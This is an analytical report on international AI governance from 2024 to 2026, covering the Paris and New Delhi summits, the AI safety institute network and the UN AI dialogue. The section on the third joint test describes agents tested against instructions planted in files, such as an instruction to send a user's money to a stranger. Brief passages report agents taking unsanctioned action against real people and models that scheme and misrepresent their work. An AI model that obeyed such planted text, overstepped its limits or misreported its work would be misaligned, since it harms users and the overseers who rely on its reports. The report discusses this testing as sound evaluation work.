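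France tried to make the refusals look unimportant. After months of preparation for the summit, it played down the value of the declaration itself, heise online reports. The Élysée, the French president's office, said that more countries might still sign in the following hours, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Neither the United States nor Britain did. The Élysée also confirmed that day that India would host the next summit, according to Hallam's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

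Macron disagreed with Vance without attacking him. In his closing speech, given after Vance had left, he said that he too wanted to cut red tape, but that people would reject AI unless regulation gave them reason to trust it. Von der Leyen, who spoke right after Vance, did not respond to his criticism and focused on European investment.

Vance used the threat of isolation against the summit's French and Indian hosts. AP's *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025) summarised his message as an offer of room on the "Trump train" from a government that had no problem leaving others behind. In the coverage of the closing day, neither host made a similar threat to the states that refused to sign. The hosts would have struggled to do so, because the Paris signatories had written no rules for those states to lose influence over.

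Only Britain faced much criticism over the damage to its reputation, mainly from campaigners. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe AI. Starmer's spokesman said no when asked whether Britain was worried about upsetting France.

The mild French response made practical sense. The declaration did not need unanimous support, so France could publish it with the signatures it had. A public quarrel would also have made it harder for India to invite the Americans a year later.

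### Did the summit fail?

The refusal of two major powers to sign is an obvious reason to call Paris a failure. Torchio called the refusals a sign of a "troubling crisis of multilateralism". Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that the United States and Britain host most of the leading companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks) and have the strongest expertise in testing such systems. The series also lost support among governments that had signed. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end because this one had produced so little.

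The text the two countries rejected contained almost nothing about frontier AI, so their signatures would have done little for safety. France had pushed that subject aside before the refusals. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, delegates were told from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Bengio's report was discussed in a back room, and participating organisations hurriedly arranged their own sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

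The commitments companies had made in Seoul also got little attention in Paris. Caroli found that many of the signatories had complied, but none presented its framework at the summit. They presented new products instead. The deadline apparently got some companies to act, even though the host had lost interest in the results.

People who cared about frontier risk therefore had their own reasons to reject the statement. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some critics of the refusals, including Tasioulas and colleagues, welcomed the shift from what they called "AI safety" rhetoric to human rights and work. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital thought the communiqué mattered far less than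 the new institutions and the money behind them, Computer Weekly reported.

Paris could also be seen as a success. The United States sent Vance, on his first foreign trip as vice president, when it could have sent a junior official, which suggests that the administration saw some value in the series. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh commends France for bringing both the United States and China to the discussions. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in 2026, and the United States attended.

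Vance's attendance is weaker evidence than it sounds. He also held talks with Macron and von der Leyen, so the summit was not his only reason for coming, and he used it mainly to attack the hosts' policies. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for doing so. His attendance shows that the summit was useful to him as a place to make a speech. India, not the United States, kept the series going by offering to host.

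The Paris summit served France's own aims well and kept the series on schedule. But it failed to do what the founders of the series intended, and France was more responsible for that than the two governments that refused to sign.

Supporters of the original aims disagreed about what to do next. Torchio wanted Europe to stay fully engaged, because she still saw the summits as the best hope for international coordination. Ó hÉigeartaigh opposed steering the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals, because he thought a meeting that tried to cover everything would produce only watered-down results. He wanted governments to handle the most dangerous risks through smaller channels with technical and security experts, and he expected the United States to find a narrow agenda easier to accept.

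## New Delhi, February 2026: a broader agenda and a second test of American participation

India did not try to return the series to frontier risk. Two months before the summit, S. Krishnan, the civil servant in charge of organising it, said at an event that India had tried to "move away from the emphasis on safety and other issues" and concentrate on what AI could do for human development (transcribed in CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*, 2025). The approach came from Narendra Modi, who had repeatedly told officials to view AI positively and without fear.

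### What the summit offered a sceptic

France had already replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name, and India replaced "action" with "impact". In a prospectus published by the Embassy of India, Kathmandu (2025), the Indian government promised to move from political statements to "tangible progress" and complained that a few countries and companies held most of the world's AI resources. The new name gave a government that thinks talk of danger holds back innovation one less reason to stay away, because it could attend a meeting about AI's impact without believing that AI is dangerous.

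The stress on development and access gave most governments something they wanted. Krishnan argued that AI could let poorer countries skip stages of development. In a country with too few doctors, he said, diagnostic tools could help the existing ones get better results. The theme also suited both large powers, because China has made AI training and support for developing countries part of its diplomacy and the United States has AI to sell to them.

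India invited more than a hundred countries, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 begins in New Delhi* (2026). China received a formal invitation, which Indian media covered prominently before Beijing had replied. Zhu Rongsheng, a Chinese researcher quoted in the Global Times' *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025), thought India wanted to present itself as neutral by inviting both AI powers, and to improve relations with China, with which it had recently resumed direct flights. When China accepted, India's consul general in Shanghai spoke of "growing positive momentum" between the two countries, according to NDTV's *China joins India's AI Impact Summit, signalling thaw in tech diplomacy*. Beijing could therefore attend for the sake of its relations with India, regardless of its view of the summit.

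Governments could also influence the results early. About 14 countries co-chaired working groups with India, and Krishnan said his officials were talking to their American counterparts "at multiple levels". Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University served as the Chinese expert in the resilience group and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents, according to the university's I-AIIG (*I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings*, 2026). A government that has helped write a document is less likely to be surprised by it and may find it harder to reject.

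India also planned an exhibition of more than 50,000 square metres, with national pavilions, large companies and over 400 start-ups. Estimates of attendance run from 300,000 to 500,000. The heads of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic came. Outlook India's *India Invites US CFOs At AI Impact Summit 2026* reported that India's ambassador in Washington had urged American chief financial officers to use the summit to explore investments. All this gave the American government a commercial reason to attend even if it had no interest in the declaration.

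The exhibition also benefited India. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, counted more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, according to Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Much of this was probably Indian money. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, lists $110 billion from Reliance over seven years and $100 billion from Adani by 2035.

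### Who endorsed the declaration, and when

The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the summit's declaration. On Friday 20 February, when the summit was due to end, Vaishnaw told reporters there was "huge consensus" and that India was "just trying to maximize the number" of endorsers, which he hoped would exceed 80. Common Dreams, which reported his remarks, expected the United States not to endorse the declaration.

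India released the declaration late on Saturday with the support of 86 countries and two international organisations. These included all three powers and Russia, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by the following Tuesday. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

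Support had spread since Paris. Of the 90 countries on that list, 39 are not on Canada's list of Paris signatories. They include five of the six Bletchley signatories that did not sign in Paris (all but Turkey) and many smaller developing countries, such as Bhutan, Fiji and Mozambique. Seven Paris signatories are missing from the Indian list, including Nigeria and South Africa, an awkward gap for a host that claimed to speak for the developing world.

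The United States and China both sent less senior officials to New Delhi than to Paris. The United States had sent its vice president to Paris, but in New Delhi its delegation was led by Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy. Officials from the State and Commerce departments and the American ambassador came with him, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). China had sent a vice-premier to Paris and sent a vice minister of science, Chen Jiachang, to New Delhi. One participant called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* attributes the low turnout to an overlap with Chinese New Year. Officials from China's foreign and science ministries did attend, so the participant was probably referring to the companies and researchers who stayed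 at home.

### Rejecting global governance and signing anyway

Kratsios spoke on the Friday, the day before the declaration came out. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that governance had to be local because it should serve particular people's needs, and that countries did not help their citizens by joining efforts that were "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

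He called the series' move from safety to action to impact "clearly a positive development", but said it might be little more than "cosmetic" because too many forums still maintained an atmosphere of fear. He cited the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as an example. He also described climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that served as excuses for bureaucratic control.

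Kratsios said that regulatory frameworks protecting the public interest were necessary to earn people's trust, and that the administration was working with legislators on a national one. But he objected to other governments, or a body they set up, having a say in it.

Most of the rest was a sales pitch. Kratsios offered developing countries finance from several American agencies to buy American AI, a scheme to include their leading companies in the export packages, and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps. He also used the isolation argument, but to promote buying American technology rather than attending summits. He warned that countries that tried to build everything themselves would be "left behind", and that a focus on speculative risks "isolates developing countries" from the AI economy.

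The declaration his government endorsed a day later was easy to reconcile with all this. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times in a few pages. Signatories "take note of" a charter on spreading access to AI as "a voluntary and non-binding framework". In diplomatic usage, taking note of something means acknowledging that it exists without supporting it. They recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and good practice, as "voluntary and non-binding", and the conclusion refers again to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". They also promise to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty".

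The voluntary wording was already in the revised draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February, so it was not added at the last minute to secure the American signature. Apart from corrections to grammar and spelling, the body of the text hardly changed afterwards. The Americans had therefore probably seen the wording before Kratsios spoke, and his speech was not a demand for a weaker text. India must have settled on the wording earlier, perhaps after the talks with Washington that Krishnan mentioned.

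Nawar, in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, argues that American policy was consistent, and that Washington refused the Paris statement because it could lead to supranational constraints but accepted the New Delhi declaration because it stayed within voluntary coordination. That can only be part of the explanation, because the Paris statement was also non-binding. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) more cautiously suggests that the endorsement might reveal some openness to voluntary cooperation. Relations with India probably mattered too. India joined Pax Silica, the American-led technology alliance, on the sidelines of the summit, and it would have been awkward for Washington to reject a new partner's declaration that same week.

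China's position was almost the reverse. In his speech on 19 February, Chen presented Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative and called for action on a UN resolution about helping countries build AI capacity. He also said that countries had to face AI's risks together. Within three days, both powers had endorsed the same text, which they could do because it left out the question they disagreed on.

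Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to sign in Paris. It had complained then that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The New Delhi declaration addresses neither subject, beyond a general recognition that AI systems should be secure. If those had been Britain's main objections, it should have liked this text even less. Its decision to sign therefore strengthens the suspicion that it refused in Paris partly to avoid diverging from Washington. It may also have wanted to please India, however, as Krishnan said India had found Britain a "very keen partner" in some of the preparations.

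### Paris and New Delhi compared

| | Paris statement, February 2025 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from frontier AI | Signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments launched there. The only specific risk they promise to address is to "information integrity". | The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear. Signatories call it important to understand "potential security aspects" and recognise "industry-led voluntary measures". |
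| Role of the United Nations | Signatories acknowledge UN resolutions and reaffirm their commitment to start a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI. | No reference to the UN. Signatories will work in a way that complements "existing international and other initiatives". |
| Duty to report or follow up | No duty to report. Signatories name four coming events at which to "follow up on our commitments". | No duty to report and no named event. Signatories "look forward to continued cooperation" to turn aspirations into action. |

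The Paris and New Delhi texts are closer on frontier risk than the missing words suggest, because the signatories in Paris had already dropped the severe-risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. They did refer to the earlier summits, though, so a later host could cite the Paris text when asking what had become of the companies' commitments. The signatories in New Delhi mentioned no earlier summit.

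The change on the UN is much larger. The text does not mention the organisation, although India had held a promotional event with France at UN headquarters in December, which the UN secretary-general's technology envoy attended (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

The declaration also omits "inclusive" and "sustainable", two words that the Americans had disliked in Paris, according to press reports. The absence of "inclusive" is striking because Krishnan had called inclusion critical. Outlook India's preview listed "Safe AI" and "Inclusion" among the summit's themes. The corresponding headings in the declaration are "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". MeriTalk noted that the wording on security and industry-led measures matches positions the Trump administration has taken. The most likely explanation is that India chose its wording with Washington in mind, although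 the only evidence for this is the wording itself.

### The safety work that continued

Vaishnaw claimed afterwards that "safety and trust were at the centrestage", according to NDTV's *We Democratised AI*. His claim is hard to reconcile with the declaration or with what Krishnan had said in December. People did discuss safety in New Delhi, but mostly away from the main stage.

Yoshua Bengio presented the new edition of the International AI Safety Report, which covers AI agents and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises to add certain safeguards if a model proves to have a certain dangerous capability. The OECD held a panel on its system for company disclosures under the G7's Hiroshima process, where speakers said a second version was on the way. Brookings and the civil society group AI Safety Connect ran a dialogue on the science of frontier safety. Wang Jingyu, a Tsinghua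 researcher travelling with the Chinese delegation, took part and also met experts from Oxford. Much of the discussion at such events was about how hard it has become to test models as they outgrow existing benchmarks.

Even Kratsios presented a relevant initiative, an industry-led American effort to develop "open, and secure" standards for AI agents. A government that dislikes the word "safety" may still do some safety work under the name of standards.

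Companies also agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, so that researchers can study the effects on jobs and productivity, and to test their models better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Such testing could reveal safeguards that only work in English, but it falls far short of the Seoul commitments on severe risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about those risks, told Nolan it was a good sign that there were "any commitments at all" and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

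### Was the breadth worth it?

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, has attended all four summits and makes the best case for India's approach. People in New Delhi discussed crop yields, public services and family incomes. In *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, Singh and Cuéllar (2026) argue that this does not dilute the safety agenda, because the rest of the world will only join an agenda that also covers its own concerns. Cuéllar compares the summits to the eradication of smallpox and the protection of the ozone layer, where progress looked slow and messy to those involved. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News, in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, that it was good for the world not to see AI only as a race between America and China.

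Some attendees were pleasantly surprised. Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, found so much emphasis on cooperation and shared tools that the summit almost seemed like a return to the discussions at Bletchley.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. According to Nolan, some attendees had hoped that countries outside the United States and China would form a coalition to challenge the two powers' dominance of AI, but they made little progress towards one. The declaration's endorsers called for wider access to AI without acknowledging how few countries and companies control the computing power it needs.

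Defenders are right that India got every major power to sign one text and brought in dozens of new countries. But the broad agenda doesn't explain the American signature, because Paris had one too, and the United States attended but refused to sign. Unlike the Paris text, India's left out the UN, the word "risk" and the two adjectives the Americans reportedly disliked, and it limited the environment to a short passage on energy and natural resources. India could have added a paragraph on testing frontier models and still kept its sessions on farming and health and its hundred guests. It is unknown whether the Americans would have signed that version, and India does not seem to have wanted to test this.

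How much was lost also depends on whether people use the meetings for work that the declaration omits. Iran and Israel both endorsed the text, as did Russia and Ukraine, so it was never likely to demand much. A Chinese researcher and his Oxford counterparts could still meet in New Delhi because their governments were willing to be there. But a side event gives no government a task to complete before the next summit, and New Delhi produced no promise on frontier risk that Switzerland, the 2027 host, could ask anyone to keep. Cuéllar himself thinks governments and companies still do not take the risk of losing control of AI seriously enough, and he cites early evidence of models that scheme and misrepresent what they are doing.

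## The network of AI safety institutes: technical cooperation below the summits

Much of the safety work at the New Delhi summit took place away from the main stage. One of the groups due to meet there, the network of government AI safety institutes, had worked this way since 2024. The institutes' staff test models by giving them tasks, such as hacking exercises, and recording what the models can do and whether their safeguards hold. They also advise others on running these tests. Some institutes examine new models before release, but the American institute does this under voluntary agreements, so developers can refuse.

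The network was launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, following up a statement of intent from the Seoul summit. Its first members were institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the European Commission. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that would help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to minimise harm.

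The membership has not changed since. It is close to the group that agreed on testing at Bletchley Park, but it includes Kenya and not Germany or Italy. China and India are not members.

Before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of one model as a "proof-of-concept", according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. In December 2024 the British institute, UK AISI, announced that it and the American institute had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's release.

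### Washington renames its institute

The Trump administration took over the American institute two months after the launch. The institute had no part in the Paris summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). An early draft of the announcement about its future kept most of its duties, including international work, and kept "safety" in its new name. But when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the reform on 3 June 2025, the new name was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

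The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave CAISI duties that were less of a break with the past than Lutnick's complaint of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" suggests. CAISI would still write testing guidelines, make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Ministers in Seoul had also worried about chemical and biological weapons, as well as systems that escape human oversight, which Lutnick did not mention.

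The rest of the mandate was more competitive. CAISI was to examine the AI systems of America's adversaries, including for hidden backdoors. Abroad, it was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help ensure American "dominance" of AI standards. A network in which governments agree on how to test models is an obvious place to influence those standards, so the mandate gave the United States a reason to stay.

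By October 2026 the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives it almost the same mandate as Lutnick did, with "SI" in place of "AI".

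### Did the Americans keep taking part?

The United States kept its membership but seems to have dropped out of the joint tests. The network's second exercise checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every other member except the United States as a participant. The results came out on 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration, so the United States may have opted out before he took office. It was also absent from the third exercise, in July 2025, and the change of government is a likelier explanation for that absence.

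In February 2026, a year after Paris, however, NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* credited the American institute, CAISI, with founding the network in November 2024, when the institute still had its original name. The announcements of the network's last two reported meetings list the United States as a member but do not name attendees, so it is unclear how active American officials have been.

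### The network drops "safety" too

At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. It did not mention American politics, although the new name suits an American government that dislikes the word "safety". Britain had dropped the word from its own institute's name that February.

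The members then published what they agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the test, state how uncertain the results are and allow for differences between languages. These are fairly basic scientific practices, but governments that had disagreed over the Paris declaration accepted them.

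The network's most recent reported meeting took place in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. The network completed its first full guidance document at the same time. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as advice for independent evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, and draw out a model's best performance so that tests do not underestimate what it can do.

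Members plan to work next on guidance for testing agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. Britain has a pressing reason to want this guidance, because UK AISI found during a routine hacking test that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations.

### Inside the third joint test

The July 2025 exercise was also about agents. The network published the results when it met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led that on hacking.

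The institutes adapted most of the tasks on fraud and leaks from public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives a total of about 1,500, which must count each task once for each of the nine languages. These included English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu.

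The agents faced three kinds of situation:

- A user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused outright.
- A user made a harmless request, but a file that the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent had to ignore the instruction without refusing the original request.
- A user made a harmless request with a trap in it, such as posting a set of tweets when one of them contained a password. The agent passed if it avoided the harm or asked the user what to do.

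The tools were simulated, so the agents moved no real money and posted no real tweets. One agent ran on a large closed model and the other on a smaller open-weight model, which anyone can download. The institutes called them Model A and Model B and did not reveal who had made them. They used two more models to judge the agents' behaviour, and human annotators then checked the judgements.

The agents passed only about 40% of the tasks in English. Model A's best result in any language was about 57% and Model B's about 35%, while the best pass rates in an earlier test of ordinary conversations had reached about 99%. UK AISI says this comparison is only a rough guide because the two exercises used different models and topics. Agents also failed if they refused a harmless request or, in the tasks with a trap, could not work the tools, so a failure did not always mean that an agent had done something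 dangerous.

The judging models disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. Governments therefore can't yet save money by having models do the grading alone.

In the hacking exercises, Britain, Australia and the EU tested two open models under different settings. Doubling each attempt's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) produced almost no extra successes. The models also ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, which may have made them look less capable than they were.

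### What the sceptics gained

Britain did not have to endorse a political text to take part in the joint exercises. It co-led the second, whose results came out the day before it refused to sign the Paris declaration. In the third, it learned which settings were worth adjusting before paying for larger hacking tests, and institutes in Australia, Canada, Kenya, Korea and the EU analysed the transcripts.

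The United States could read the results for free. It gained more from the guidance document completed in Seoul, which builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American publication on evaluation. The US government wants American standards to spread, and the network is helping with that.

The Americans also kept testing models with Britain outside the network's joint exercises. In July 2026 the two countries' institutes examined the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model trailed the leading American ones. Other governments are more likely to believe such a finding from two countries than from Washington alone.

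### Cheap, useful and little noticed

The network may have survived because technical work costs little, helps those who do it and attracts little attention. The American institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Kenya could make a real contribution with ten tasks and people fluent in Kiswahili. The network held its last two reported meetings alongside academic conferences, did not name the models in its third joint test and has no leaders' declaration for a president to reject.

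All of this probably helped, but it does not show that technical cooperation outlasts political forums. The network is two years old, and the summits have continued throughout that time. The network has also depended partly on the summits, since leaders launched the idea in Seoul and the members planned to meet at the New Delhi summit. Velasco and colleagues wanted to make such contact regular.

The network has also survived partly by narrowing its aims. In 2024 its members intended to suggest solutions to the risks of advanced AI, but by December 2025 they described their task as measuring what AI can do. They had still not settled whether a test should come with a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm. A government can follow all the agreed practices without deciding how dangerous a model must be before someone holds it back, a limit that ministers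 in Seoul had promised to work out. Better measurement is still useful, because no such limit would work without reliable tests.

China's absence is harder to remedy. American officials have tested several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but no Chinese institute helps write the network's methods. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched its own international evaluation initiative and invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources. This could lead to the two separate approaches to safety that Viscount Camrose warned about before Bletchley.

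Admitting China would also have drawbacks, though. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details such as data on biological hazards and methods of defeating safeguards. Members would probably share less of this information if a Chinese institute joined, and the United States might leave.

The network also depends on the United States, more for access to the most advanced models than for joint tests, which the other institutes have run without it. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. If CAISI stopped cooperating, the other institutes would have to rely on whatever access they could negotiate with the companies themselves.

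The American institute had a turbulent year in 2026. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. A presidential order in June set up a voluntary scheme to give the government access to new models before release, but it put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave NIST only a consultative role, according to Tanner and colleagues. In August members of Congress began asking why the institute had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House.

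Some observers hope that being closer to the president will bring the institute more money and prominence. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House will soften or suppress the institute's findings to please the industry. Being small and obscure may have protected the institute in 2025, but once AI agents were making headlines, the White House wanted more control over the people who test them.

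The institute still publishes some work. On 24 November 2026 it invited public comments, due by 22 February, on draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft. But the guidance covers how to test, and Congress had asked about the results of tests on particular systems.

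## The United Nations dialogue and scientific panel on AI

The United Nations' forum on AI is open to every state, unlike the small network of institutes. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the forum and a scientific panel on 26 August 2025. It had promised both in the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital technology from September 2024.

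### Two mandates in one resolution

The UN General Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They review existing research and publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.

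The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the topics and write a summary, so the first meeting produced no declaration for governments to sign or refuse. Both the dialogue and the scientific panel deal only with civilian AI.

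The panel's future looks more secure than the dialogue's. Tanner and colleagues reported in August 2026 that participants at a Brookings discussion noted the panel's three-year remit, while the dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution is more ambiguous, because it provides for the dialogue to meet "annually" but names venues only for 2026 and 2027. It also lets the Assembly reconsider both bodies at a later review of the Compact.

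### Washington's objections

American reluctance to give the UN a large role in AI predates the Trump administration. An early draft of the Compact recognised "the central role of the UN" in AI governance, but Devex reported in 2024 that the Biden administration was dampening hopes for such a role.

The Trump administration nevertheless let the founding resolution pass by consensus, although it objected to another resolution the same day. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States demanded a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it. The record mentions no American statement on AI. The administration may have seen little harm in a meeting that could not make decisions.

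The United States made its opposition public a month later, at a Security Council debate the day before the dialogue's formal launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. On 12 February 2026, it insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting alongside it. American allies in Europe and Asia voted with Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

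The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" new technology. Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank.

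The American complaint describes the two bodies poorly, since the panel may not prescribe policies and the dialogue cannot regulate anyone. It makes more sense as a worry about what they might lead to. The resolution tells the co-chairs of the second dialogue to seek "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", and a government that rejects global governance on principle would rather stop that process early.

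Shortly before the Geneva meeting, a US State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The White House was concerned that adversaries such as Russia and China could shape any standards that a transnational body wrote.

In July the United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to Geneva rather than a minister. Tanner and colleagues report that she spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Washington had called the dialogue an overreach five months earlier, so sending even a working-level delegate showed some willingness to take part.

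### What universal membership changes

The UN dialogue depends much less on any one government than the AI summits do. The resolution fixes the year and the city, and the president of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs. If the United States stays away, the meeting takes place without it. When the United States voted against the panel's members, the Assembly appointed them anyway.

But a majority of states does not control much frontier AI. According to the panel's report, about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and about 15% is in China. Even if every other government agreed on how to test frontier models, American companies could ignore the agreement unless the US government enforced it. The dialogue's current mandate also does not provide for binding rules.

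The United States could also hurt the two bodies financially. The resolution provides staff support only "within existing resources" and otherwise invites voluntary contributions. The president has already told officials to withdraw from several global bodies and slash funding for others, according to Nextgov.

Universal membership also affects the agenda. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need for AI. Most other groups put safety first, according to the EIN Presswire press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*. France and India chose to broaden their summits, but a forum of 193 states is likely to end up with a development agenda whoever chairs it.

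### Two days in Geneva

The first dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs later counted delegations from 163 countries. Even the lower figure is far more countries than any AI summit has attracted. More than 60 ministers attended.

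António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for much more than the dialogue could deliver. He called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and shared ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He also proposed a child safety pledge that would require AI companies to prove a system is safe before children can use it, prevent it from making sexual images of children, and connect any child in distress to a person who can help. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, had the more modest aim of getting governments to understand their differences better and find areas of agreement.

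China focused on what most governments wanted. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke on "Bridging AI Divides", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). In February, China had urged the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". This position requires little of Beijing and puts it on the side of developing countries, which it is also courting by proposing its own AI cooperation organisation.

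Roberto Viola of the European Commission described the EU's risk-based rules as something to share with others and stressed the need for scientific evidence, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said his country would set up a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems. This was one of the more concrete safety announcements, though Germany did not need the dialogue to make it.

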